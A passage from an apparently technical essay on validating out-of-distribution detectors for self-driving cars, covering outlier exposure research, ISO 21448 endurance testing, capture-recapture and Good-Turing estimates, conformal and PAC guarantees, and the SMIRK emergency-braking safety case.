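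The Tiny ImageNet experiment is better evidence than the CIFAR results that exposure helps with kinds of object absent from training. Its test outliers included 800 ImageNet classes that the classifier had not learned, and the auxiliary set excluded all images from the 1,000-class dataset containing them. Exposure still reduced false alarms on those 800 classes from 67.3% to 11.6%, though the auxiliary set's remaining 21,000 or so classes may have included close relatives of the tested ones.

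*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a further check, using training outliers from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which requires training and test categories to differ. Training on these outliers improved detection on most of the test sets but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A car with this problem might become less certain about a pedestrian in fog, and so brake or ask for help more often.

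### How few outliers can suffice

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found that a detector trained with a small collection of outliers can still detect outliers well, which is evidence that it learns more than the kinds it saw. In their main experiments, one class, such as airplanes, was normal and every other class in the test was an outlier. They trained a plain two-way classifier to separate the normal class from random images in ImageNet-22K, excluding the classes in the 1,000-class dataset from which the test outliers came.

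A detector needed only about 256 random outliers in training to beat the best previous method, which had an average AUROC of 91.6% on 30 ImageNet classes. With the full auxiliary set, the average was 97.7%. A sample of 256 can't have included an example of everything in the test, so this result is some of the strongest evidence that a detector can learn more than a list of known outliers.

Liznerski and colleagues also report that one outlier can be enough for an average AUROC of 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. They found the outlier with an evolutionary search that kept the images that gave the best test results, so a developer without the test outliers couldn't choose one this way. The worst single outlier gave the plain classifier an AUROC of 26.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

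Their other experiments show where random photographs stop helping:

- When the normal images covered many classes and only one class was an outlier, the detectors needed more outliers to do well.
- On photographs of manufactured goods with small defects, one of their best methods reached an AUROC of about 70% with random photographs as outliers. A specialised method reached about 99%.
- On images of textures, adding more random photographs made little difference.

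A road camera records many normal classes, and some hazards, such as a strap hanging from a truck, differ slightly from normal. Both features make its task more like the harder cases than like the airplane test.

Liznerski and colleagues then removed the training outliers. They used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and measured whether an image matched "a photo of a", followed by the name of the normal class, better than "a photo of something". The AUROC was 99.88% on the 30 ImageNet classes but 59.0% on handwritten digits. CLIP's training data may have included many of the supposed outliers, as Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge, though they cite tests in which removing overlapping data made little difference on average. Still, it is harder for a tester to find anything new to a model that has been trained on more data.

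### Later methods for choosing and making outliers

Since 2018, researchers have put much of their effort into improving auxiliary outliers. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason to make these outliers diverse. They bound a detector's error by a sum that includes its training error, its complexity and a "distribution shift error", which reflects the difference between auxiliary and real outliers.

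They argue that making the auxiliary set more diverse can't raise the upper bound on error. Some of the detectors that perform as well as possible on the auxiliary set will do badly on real outliers. Adding new classes to the set rules out some of these top-performing detectors and admits no new ones, so the worst remaining detector can't be worse than before.

This result supports using broad sets, but it doesn't estimate recall for unanticipated novelty. It lowers only an upper bound on the error, so a particular detector's actual error could still rise. It also assumes that the auxiliary outliers are a subset of the real ones and that a detector that is best on all real outliers would also be best on the auxiliary set. Yao and colleagues state that the shift error doesn't vanish for a fixed auxiliary set. They try to reduce it by blending pairs of outliers into new ones, assuming that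 a blend of two classes belongs to neither.

Other methods generate outliers from scratch. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes making photo-realistic outliers with a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step. The method aims for images at the boundary of the normal data, which should be the most useful for training the classifier. *GOOD* (2025) also steers a diffusion model towards rare images, but notes that the model's training may limit their variety.

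A generator may also produce images that aren't outliers. In *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) show generated "outliers" that contain a normal class, such as a horse, and find that detection gets worse as the share of such images grows. *BootOOD* (2025) avoids outside images by making artificial outliers from the classifier's internal representation of normal images.

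Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, applied the idea to roads. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene, and used an image generator to add objects from the resulting 90 classes to street photographs. They then trained object detectors, which locate and label objects, to treat these as an additional class. On two sets of real photographs, RoadObstacle and LostAndFound, one detector located 85% and 65% of the unfamiliar objects, compared with 25% and 29% for a version trained without synthetic outliers.

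Twenty of the 90 classes also occurred in the test sets, so Ilyas and colleagues retrained without them. For comparison, they also retrained without 20 classes that didn't occur in the test sets. The scores below are average precision on LostAndFound. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places them accurately and raises fewer false detections.

| Training outliers | DINO-DETR | Grounding DINO |
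|---|---|---|
| All 90 classes | 32.0 | 29.2 |
| Without 20 classes that occur in the tests | 30.5 | 25.6 |
| Without 20 classes that do not | 31.5 | 25.1 |

Removing the tested classes from the list harmed one detector slightly more than removing other classes did, and harmed the other detector slightly less. Having the tested objects on the list evidently mattered little, which is good evidence that the detectors could find objects that were not on it. But both detectors had already learned from large collections of everyday objects before Ilyas and colleagues began, so an object missing from the list may not have been new to them.

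*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports an experiment with the opposite result. A network learned keyboards and porcupines as normal classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "outlier" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as outliers but failed on hamsters and mice. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because this one used only two kinds of training outlier rather than 90. Together they suggest that variety helps, but that a detector can still miss an outlier that resembles a normal class more than it resembles any training outlier.

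Recent benchmark gains are large, but they don't show whether the ability is general. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns one compact description of the features of normal images and another for auxiliary outliers, then scores each input by which description fits it better. When 95% of normal images were accepted, the method missed 4.4% of outliers on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, compared with 13.8% for plain outlier exposure. On ImageNet, the figures were 36.3% and 61.9%.

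On that ImageNet benchmark, a detector trained without outliers missed 49.5% of outliers, fewer than plain exposure did. It also beat the new method on outliers far from the normal data, missing 27.9% against 31.5%. Because the new score depends partly on resemblance to the auxiliary outliers, it is unclear how the score would respond to an input that resembles neither them nor the normal data. *GAFD-CC* (2025) argues that exposure in general depends on how representative the auxiliary data are and can bias a detector towards the kinds of outlier it has seen.

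### The comparison with seeded software faults

Software engineers use a method similar to using chosen outliers to learn about unknown ones. To estimate how many faults remain in a program, they insert known faults and ask testers, who don't know where these are, to look for any faults. The share of inserted faults that the testers find is an estimate of the share of real faults they find.

Suppose engineers insert 100 faults into a program, and the testers find 80 of them along with 40 real ones. If the testers also find 80% of the real faults, the program had 40 / 0.8 = 50 real faults, and 10 remain. This estimate of the unseen faults depends on the assumption that real faults are as easy to find as inserted ones. If the testers find only 20% of the real faults, the program had 200, and 160 remain.

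In the car's case, the chosen outliers correspond to the inserted faults. Suppose the detector flags 97% of these outliers in a test, and engineers who review the fleet's flags later find 97 objects that nobody had anticipated. They would see the same 97 flags whether the detector's recall on unanticipated objects was 97% or 50%. At 97%, the fleet encountered 100 such objects and the detector missed 3. At 50%, the fleet encountered 194 and the detector missed 97.

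A broad outlier set allows a partial check on the assumption. Just as engineers can insert many kinds of fault and see whether testers find them at similar rates, a detector's developers can compare results across many kinds of outlier. Similar results would make it more plausible that the next kind will be no harder. But in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, the scene classifier's false alarm rate at 95% recall after exposure ranged from zero on house numbers to 87.5% on unfamiliar scenes. A tester who hadn't thought to include unfamiliar scenes would have reported an average of 19.7% instead of 28.2%.

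## The view that unanticipated events can be counted without being named

A tester who can't list every outlier can drive the car for a long time and count the outliers that turn up. Nobody has to think of ice plates beforehand, and the outliers appear in roughly the proportions that later drivers will meet. Engineers who favour this approach can accept the sceptics' objection to hand-picked test sets. They rely instead on statistical methods for estimating how much a sample has missed.

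### Clause 11 and drives without events

To satisfy Clause 11 of ISO 21448, a manufacturer needs a "validation target", a test result that would support the claim that the residual risk meets the acceptance criterion. ISO's example is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The current standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). A long drive depends less on what testers can imagine than tests of selected cases do.

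The length of the drive follows from a short calculation. If hazardous events occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

3 / n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 30,000 hours without an event support the claim that such events happen at most once every 10,000 hours.

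Annex C of the standard contains a more general version for any level of confidence C:

required distance = −ln(1 − C) / λ.

Betschinske and colleagues work through the calculation for automatic emergency braking. Engineers divide the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year. To use invented figures, if there were one collision every 3 million km, a safety factor of 2 would allow the system to brake wrongly at most once every 6 million km. To show with 63% confidence that the system meets this limit, the car would have to travel 6 million km without braking wrongly. The distance rises to 18 million km for 95% confidence and 28 million km for 99%.

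The 2019 text of the standard mentions a confidence level of 63%, at which the test distance is 1/λ. A car exactly at the limit of acceptable risk would pass that test 37% of the time. The 2022 edition requires "sufficient confidence", but Betschinske and colleagues found no required level in it.

If the car brakes wrongly during the drive, it fails. Engineers can't then extend the test, because this would give an unsafe car more chances to pass by luck. A safe car can fail too. At 95% confidence, a car with half the permitted rate of events passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate passes 74% of the time. Sequential tests let engineers continue after an event because they have stopping rules for any number of events. However, Betschinske and colleagues calculate that these tests shorten the minimum distance only if engineers accept a high chance of rejecting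 good cars.

An endurance run has a large advantage over a detector test because it measures the detector, the fallback and the rest of the car together. In the earlier example, a detector with 97% recall missed one unidentified hazardous scenario about every 79,000 hours. A manufacturer could support that rate directly with about 236,000 hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, without knowing the detector's recall.

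The engineers still choose where and when to drive. ISO's 2019 example for emergency braking assigns 50% of the data to daytime, 35% to night and 15% to dusk, with 5% each for fog and snow. The engineers don't choose what appears on the road in fog, but the result will be too optimistic if they drive in it too little. The 2019 text therefore calls for a justification that the inputs represent the conditions in which people will use the car.

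### Kinds that appear only once

Most long drives do produce surprises, and these contain information about the surprises still to come. Suppose engineers divide their recordings into 100,000 road segments and note any novelty in each, with at most one kind per segment. Some kinds turn up repeatedly, while 40 turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next segment shows a kind not seen so far is

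kinds seen exactly once / segments = 40 / 100,000 = 0.0004,

or one segment in 2,500.

This is because 40 of the 100,000 segments each show a kind of novelty that appears in none of the others. Each of those 40 would have shown something new to a person who had seen the other 99,999, so the next segment should have about a 40 in 100,000 chance of doing the same. This holds if the segments are independent and the next one comes from the same source. The count of 40 could easily have been a dozen higher or lower by chance.

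Engineers can use this method to find out whether they face a heavy tail, without naming any of the kinds of surprise they have not yet seen. Koopman's example of a billion test miles includes about 1,000 surprises. If these come from 100 equally common kinds, almost no kind will have appeared only once. If they come from 100,000 equally common kinds, about 990 of the surprises will each be the only one of its kind, so about 99% of future surprises will also be of new kinds.

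The same reasoning gives an estimate of recall on unseen kinds. Suppose the car's detector flagged 30 of the 40 one-off kinds and its developers hadn't trained it on any of them. Each was absent from the rest of the sample, as the next new kind will be, so the estimated recall on the next new kind is 75%, with a 95% lower bound of about 61%. This is more relevant to the novelty claim than 970 flags on 1,000 chosen images. But it assumes that the engineers found all the one-off kinds, including the ones the detector missed.

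The result also depends on what counts as a kind. Few kinds will appear only once if engineers file ladders, buckets and mattresses under "lost cargo", but many will if they distinguish every object by size and colour. In data from wearable motion sensors, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026, *Blind-Spot Mass*) found 14 states when they distinguished only activities, 44 when they added the tilt of the sensor and 78 when they also added the intensity of movement. With still finer definitions, about 95% of the data lay in states with fewer than five examples.

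That 95% measures how much of the data lies in rare states. Pal and colleagues calculated it from observed frequencies, which give an unseen state a probability of zero, so it isn't a Good-Turing estimate. Still, it shows how much the answer can depend on how states are defined, and merging states can only make coverage look better. For a detector, the categories should be fine enough that recall is similar within each one, but engineers may not know in advance which differences affect recall.

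JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), from a German reliability consultancy, describes a related method for the unknown risk in ISO 21448. Engineers compare each recorded scenario with a database and note the time whenever a new one appears. New scenarios should become rarer as the campaign continues, and JHP fits a curve to the falling rate, using the Crow-AMSAA model from reliability engineering. In the model's usual form, the expected number of kinds after t segments is proportional to t^b, and the current rate of new kinds is

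b × kinds found so far / t.

With 80 kinds in 100,000 segments and b equal to 0.5, the rate is again 0.0004. This method uses the whole history of the campaign instead of only the kinds seen once, but the forecast is wrong if the curve changes shape.

### Two detectors and one set of novelties

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. Engineers can do something similar with two detectors. Suppose they run both on a fleet's recordings, discard the false alarms, and find that detector A flagged 80 real novelties and detector B flagged 60, including 48 that both flagged.

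Detector A therefore found 48 of B's 60 novelties, or 80%. If it found the same share of all novelties, its recall is 80% and the total is

80 × 60 / 48 = 100.

Between them, the detectors flagged 92 different novelties, which leaves 8 that both missed.

This calculation, called capture-recapture, assumes that A is no more likely to flag a novelty that B flagged than one that B missed. Suppose the recordings also contain 100 novel objects that both detectors score as ordinary trucks. The counts are still 80, 60 and 48, and A's estimated recall is still 80%. But there are now 200 novelties, so A's true recall is 40%.

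Milder correlation also inflates the estimate. If both detectors have a true recall of r and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the estimated recall is

r + ρ × (1 − r).

| True recall | Estimate if misses are independent | Estimate if ρ = 0.3 | Estimate if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 60% | 60% | 72% | 84% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 72% |

The error is largest for the worst detectors, which is the opposite of what a safety test needs.

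A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for neural networks. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks to classify small images and varied their training data, architecture and starting weights. Even the most diverse networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.60. These were classification errors on simple datasets, so missed outliers on a road may have a higher or lower correlation.

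Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the correlation more effectively by giving the networks different views of the same object, as different sensors might, but the errors still weren't independent. They could also train the networks to have uncorrelated errors, but this made the individual networks worse. Capture-recapture would therefore work better with a camera and a laser scanner than with two camera networks, but engineers would still have to test whether the two sensors tend to miss the same objects.

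### Who finds the novelties that the detector missed?

The most serious objection to counting is that somebody has to notice a novelty before anyone can count it. If engineers learn of novelties only from the detector's flags, they will find no misses and calculate a recall of 100%. Capture-recapture avoids this extreme because detector B can reveal some of the novelties that detector A misses, but not the ones that B misses too.

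Partial checks help less than they may appear to. Suppose the fleet meets 400 novelties, the detector flags 300, and reviewers notice 10 of the 100 it missed. The measured recall is 300 out of 310, or 97%, while the true recall is 75%. The error can be this large even if the fleet met every novelty on the road and nobody chose any of them.

Data from the vehicle can reveal some misses. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe monitoring during operation, which can capture emergency reactions, unexpected takeovers by the driver and transitions to a minimal risk condition. A takeover is useful evidence because the driver saw something independently of the detector, whereas a stop that the detector triggered can only count as a success. If the car fails to detect a mattress but happens to pass it in the next lane, it may record nothing unusual.

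The most reliable check is for people to review recordings whether or not the detector flagged anything. Reviewing a random sample would save time, but novelties are so rare that most samples would contain very few. Another AI model could search the recordings with less human labour, and it might recognise more kinds of object than a detector that has to run in a car. But if it tends to miss the same novelties as the detector, its results will have the same bias as capture-recapture with correlated misses.

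This objection applies more to recall than to the endurance run in Clause 11. Collisions and needless braking are usually easy to recognise, and engineers can count them without knowing what caused them. Engineers can then support a claim about hazardous behaviour even when they can't measure how well the detector detects novelty.

### How far the fleet has to drive

Suppose, for now, that reviewers find every novelty. If the detector flags n independent field novelties without a miss, the 95% lower bound on its recall is the r that solves rⁿ = 0.05. A bound of 99% requires 299 novelties. The table assumes one novelty per 100,000 km and an average speed of 50 km/h:

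| Lower bound on recall | Novelties needed, with no miss | Distance | Recordings to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.5 million km | 10,000 hours |
| 90% | 29 | 2.9 million km | 58,000 hours |
| 95% | 59 | 5.9 million km | 118,000 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 29.9 million km | 598,000 hours |

A single miss raises the number of novelties needed for a 99% bound from 299 to 473. Someone watching at normal speed for 1,700 hours a year would need about 350 years to review the recordings for the 99% bound. If novelties occur only once per million km, every distance is ten times as long.

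The moderate claims require much less driving. A manufacturer that can drive 3 million km could support a claim of 90% recall on the novelties encountered on the road. Tests on chosen outliers cannot support that claim, however many outliers they include. The novelties must be independent, though, so 20 Halloween costumes seen in one evening would not count as 20 independent novelties.

ISO 21448 allows engineers to divide such a calculation into parts. Betschinske and colleagues describe estimating the rate of a triggering condition separately from the chance that it leads to hazardous behaviour, then multiplying the two. For the detector, engineers would multiply the rate of novelties by the share of them it misses.

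When all the data come from one drive, bounding the novelty rate and the share missed separately does not reduce the driving required. With 299 novelties in 29.9 million km and none missed, the 95% upper bounds are one novelty per 91,000 km and a 1% share missed. Multiplying these gives at most one missed novelty per 9.1 million km, with at least 90% confidence. Applying the rule of three directly to the 29.9 million km without a miss gives a slightly better bound of one per 10 million km, with 95% confidence.

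Dividing the calculation saves driving only if the engineers can use cheaper data, such as recordings from earlier cars, to measure the share missed. They then have to show that those data are equivalent to what the new car will meet, which Betschinske and colleagues identify as an unsolved step in a similar method for emergency braking. The sceptics' question about representativeness applies here too, although recordings from real roads are a better starting point than chosen outliers.

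### Older results on very low failure rates

The same arithmetic applies to the aircraft software considered by Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), which had to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine. Littlewood and Strigini added that if testers know nothing else about a system, one that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running another t hours without failing. Butler and Finelli also argued that combining several versions of a program would not solve the problem, because engineers would have to assume that the versions failed independently.

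Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to cars. They calculated that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. Gottschalk and colleagues started from one death per 250 million km in Germany, which gives a required distance of 750 million km. They then required the car to be ten times safer than people and allowed perception errors to cause at most half of the remaining deaths, which raised the distance to 15 billion km.

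They also estimate that labelling the recordings from such a test by hand would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Automatic labelling could reduce the cost, but it would bring back the problem of shared errors.

These distances are far longer than the 30 million km needed for a 99% bound on recall, because deaths are much rarer than novelties. Large fleets can already drive 30 million km. Waymo reported that its taxis had driven 127 million miles (about 204 million km) without a human driver by September 2025. At one novelty per 100,000 km, they would have met about 2,000 novelties. For a fleet of this size, finding the missed novelties is harder than driving far enough to meet them.

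Nonfatal accidents are also common enough to measure. JHP compared Waymo's record in San Francisco with that of human ride-hailing drivers there. It concluded that field tests can be practical in cities because people have accidents there relatively often. The comparison supports a claim about the average accident rate, but it doesn't show how the detector responds to novelty.

Official guidance doesn't always follow the calculation. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another ISO document, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests a similar amount of road testing for Level 3 cars as for current Level 2 systems. A Level 3 car drives itself under limited conditions, while a Level 2 system only assists a driver who must watch the road. Betschinske and colleagues add that applying the Level 2 calculation to more automated cars would require an impractical test distance.

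### When the road or the software changes

All these estimates depend on future driving resembling the driving in the sample. A new type of delivery robot may become common within months, and the kinds that appeared once last year provide no information about it. A fleet that needs five years to collect 299 novelties may therefore produce a precise estimate for driving conditions that have since changed. Engineers can give more weight to recent driving, but they then have fewer novelties to count.

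Software updates create a different problem because they can change the detector's recall. The rate at which novelties occur depends on the road, so an update leaves it unchanged if the fleet still drives in the same places. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes in architecture or functionality can significantly alter a system's behaviour, so earlier results may be unrepresentative.

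After each update, engineers could replay all 299 recorded novelties through the new detector instead of repeating the whole drive. ISO's 2019 text recommends being able to run new code on data from earlier configurations. Once developers use those recordings for training or tuning, they need new novelties for the test. A replay also can't show how other drivers would have responded if the new software had braked earlier.

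*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the events that trigger hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios may be economically infeasible. This is a strong objection to a plan that relies on finding and fixing each kind of hazardous scenario, but a weaker one to estimating recall, which needs only a fair sample of novelties.

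Even a fair sample mostly reflects the common novelties. If the detector flags every plastic bag but misses one very rare, deadly kind of object, its average recall will still be excellent. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by the severity of its consequences, but engineers can assign a severity only to kinds that have already appeared.

### A guarantee on false alarms

Conformal methods let a developer control the false alarm rate without collecting any outliers. Suppose the developer sets aside 999 normal images and scores them with the detector. The detector flags a new image only if its score is higher than the 50th-highest of the 999. If the new image is also normal and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top 50 and raises a false alarm is at most 5%.

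This holds for any detector and any distribution of images, as long as the normal images are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrived makes no difference. The 5% is an average over possible sets of 999 images and over all normal inputs. If 5% of driving takes place in fog, for instance, the rate could be 3% in clear weather and 43% in fog. Pal and colleagues similarly note that errors in conformal prediction can concentrate in conditions with little data even though the average guarantee holds.

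The guarantee doesn't limit how many outliers the detector misses. A detector that gave each image a random score would also have a false alarm rate of 5%, and it would flag only 5% of outliers. The developer never had to describe an outlier, so the calculation doesn't depend on what outliers look like or how the detector scores them.

### A guarantee on misses

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, show that a developer can use unlabelled field data to limit how many outliers a detector misses, without anyone having to find or name them. The developer needs a clean set of normal images, a mixed set from the field and an upper limit on the share of outliers in the mixed set.

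The method compares how often the detector flags images in the two sets. If a share α of field images are outliers, then

recall = [share flagged in the field − (1 − α) × false alarm rate] / α.

At a threshold of 0.30, the car's detector flags 12% of normal images. If 1% of field images are outliers and the detector flags 12.83% of all field images, its recall is (12.83% − 0.99 × 12%) / 1%, or 95%. Liu and colleagues repeat this calculation at different thresholds and choose the highest one that meets the target recall, which keeps false alarms as low as possible.

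This avoids leaving missed novelties uncounted, because they are still in the mixed set and lower the share flagged. Even with a poor detector, the method preserves recall by setting a low threshold, but this produces many false alarms.

If the developer doesn't know α, an upper limit is enough. If the developer uses 2% when the true share is 1%, the formula gives a recall of about 54% instead of 95%, so the method lowers the threshold further than necessary. This causes extra false alarms but doesn't make the method miss more outliers. A value of 0.5%, below the true share, would give an impossible recall of 178%, and the method could choose a threshold that misses too many outliers. The guarantee with an upper limit also requires that outliers don't tend to score lower than normal images at any threshold. The worse-than-chance results in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues show that some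 detectors break this condition.

Rare outliers make the method very demanding. In the example, outliers raise the share of flagged images by less than one percentage point. If sampling error lowers the measured share from 12.83% to 12.73%, the estimated recall drops from 95% to 85%. In the theorem by Liu and colleagues, the number of images therefore grows roughly with 1/α². For a guaranteed recall of 90% with 95% confidence, one choice of the method's settings gives these figures:

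| Share of outliers in the field data | Images sufficient in each set |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 315,000 |
| 1% | about 35 million |
| 0.01% | about 350 billion |

The last row matches the earlier example of one outlier in 10,000 images. If images taken 10 metres apart are close to independent, as Gottschalk and colleagues suggest, 350 billion images represent 3.5 billion km of driving. Samples of these sizes are enough for the guarantee, but a particular detector may need fewer images. Liu and colleagues found, in experiments on artificial data with up to 10,000 points per set, that recall often fell short of its 95% target when samples were small and outliers were rare.

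The guarantee also requires the normal images in the field to come from the same source as the clean set. If unusual weather raises the false alarm rate from 12% to 12.1%, the formula counts the extra flags as outliers and overstates recall by about ten percentage points. Future outliers must also come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set. The developer doesn't have to know what that distribution contains, but the guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of object that appears on the road after the data are collected.

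## The view that a detector's results should carry a smaller claim

A manufacturer could stop claiming recall on unanticipated novelty and instead use the detector's results to support a claim testers can check. Some machine-learning researchers would measure how many of the model's mistakes the detector catches. Some safety engineers would claim only what the detector contributes to a particular system, in conditions they have written down.

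### Catching wrong predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that developers want to stop wrong predictions, and that novelty is only a proxy for them. They study runtime monitors, which discard some of a network's predictions while the system operates. A perfect monitor discards every wrong prediction and keeps every right one, whether or not the input resembles the training data. On the car, it would discard the prediction "truck" for a mattress, but also "pedestrian" for an ordinary cyclist on a sunny day.

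A tester can use an image's label to check whether a prediction is wrong, but has to judge where the training distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. If a tester labels the images at the 80.4% step as out-of-distribution, a detector gets credit for discarding the network's predictions on them, even though most of those predictions are right.

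To see how much this matters, they combined each of three normal datasets with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed new classes, three showed normal images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained images altered to mislead the network. Using two networks for each combination gave 54 tests. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image.

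Even this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of the tests with new classes, because the network also made mistakes on normal images. The detector did worse on altered images and on those designed to mislead.

The 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. A network that is wrong on 6.3% of normal images makes 630 errors on 10,000 of them. If the test also contains 10,000 images of new classes, and the network gets them all wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only one image in 10,000 shows something new, the same detector catches about one error in 630 and misses the rest, though many of those may do no harm, for instance if the network classifies the next video frame correctly.

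Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the target was errors or unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which flags an input when the model's internal features fall outside the range seen in training, had the highest recall on errors but not on unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD score could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors. For the other five monitors, the comparison used the threshold that best balanced recall against needless rejections. An engineer can't find that threshold without labelled examples of what the monitor should reject.

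### The errors in a test are chosen too

Changing the monitor's target from novelty to wrong predictions helps with errors on familiar inputs. Engineers can draw road images at random, label them and count the wrong predictions that the monitor discards, without having to think of the errors beforehand. If the network makes 300 errors in such a sample and the monitor discards 240, its recall on errors is 80%, with a 95% lower bound of about 76% if the errors are independent. The sample could include ISO's example of a road sign that the system mistakes for a vehicle, which a test on strange objects would leave out.

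But the change makes no difference for new kinds of object. A classifier with five classes is wrong about every mattress, so the share of mattress errors that the monitor catches is its recall on mattresses. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images in tests of error detection, but somebody has to choose those images, so the sceptics' objection still applies to them.

A single recall figure for all errors could hide a monitor's failure to detect novelties. If the random sample contains 300 errors on familiar objects and one on a novelty, a monitor that misses every novelty can still catch 80% of the errors. A manufacturer would need to report recall separately for errors on familiar objects and errors on novelties, and it would usually have too few cases of unanticipated novelty to give a useful figure.

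### From a flag to an accident avoided

Hodge and colleagues object to a different step in the usual argument, judging how safely a system would operate from its detector's recall or accuracy. They found authors who did this, as if "in-distribution" meant safe and "out-of-distribution" meant unsafe. But a system that works correctly 99% of the time may still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%, and an unfamiliar input may be harmless. In one of their examples, a robot has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should operate normally under a black ceiling, but a neural network may become very uncertain there.

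They also note that most OOD research covers only the machine-learning component. A safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, has to show how a missed or false flag affects the whole system. For the car, that includes whether the flag comes early enough to stop and what happens when the car stops unnecessarily.

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) traced these effects for a simulated robot arm. The arm had learned to pick up a box and move it to a target through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It succeeded in 99 of 100 runs under normal conditions. The researchers then changed the task in five ways and counted critical events, in which the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 cm onto the table.

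They tested three detectors, with thresholds that passed 99% of normal data. For each critical event, they replayed the run and stopped the arm at earlier and earlier moments until stopping prevented the fall. A flag counted as timely only if it came before the last moment at which stopping would have worked. These are the results for the detector that did best on average, which predicts the next movement and flags large prediction errors:

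| Change | Critical events in 100 runs | Preventable by stopping the arm | AUROC | Events flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% |

The detector had the same AUROC with the sphere and the moving box, but it warned of 81% of the critical events in time in one case and 29% in the other. Averaged over the five changes, the three detectors had AUROCs of about 0.90 and flagged between 52% and 65% of critical events in time. They also raised an alarm in more than 80% of the cases that needed no intervention. AUROC doesn't reflect the missed events or the false alarms because it counts every time step in a changed environment as an outlier,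 whether or not anything is about to fall.

Haider and colleagues list the claims that a safety argument for such a detector has to support. Engineers must show that they understand how unknown situations could arise, that the detector finds them, and that the detector, its threshold and the fallback together reduce failures. The experiment is a good model for testing whether failures decrease, but it can't show that the engineers have understood the unknown situations. Haider and colleagues concede that their five changes became known unknowns as soon as they defined them.

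### A safety case with five simple shapes

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows how small a claim can become when engineers write out the whole argument. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. Its radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds. A neural network then uses the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. If so, an OOD detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and if it doesn't, SMIRK does not brake.

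The flag can therefore keep the car from braking, whereas in the mattress example it makes the car slow down. SMIRK's engineers use the detector against "ghost braking", which they rate as a severe hazard because the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. As a safety requirement, SMIRK must discard a false detection of a pedestrian when the image looks unlike the training data. The engineers are claiming that the detector helps avoid needless braking, not that it notices dangerous novelties.

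The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction should be less accurate for images unlike the training data, so a large error triggers a flag. The engineers used the simulator's five basic shapes as outliers. They kept cylinders for development, spheres and cones for internal tests, and cubes and pyramids for a final test by engineers who had not developed the model.

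In the final test, the detector rejected every cube and pyramid that the camera network had classified as a pedestrian. Within 80 metres, the detector reduced false detections from 0.21% to 0.015% of images. The limit was 0.1%, so SMIRK would have failed this requirement without the detector.

But the detector also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, the number of images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian rose from 165 (0.18%) to 2,927 (3.2%), still within the limit of 7%. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of a male road worker. The development data contained only people in casual and business clothes, so the road worker was a novelty too, but the car should have braked for him.

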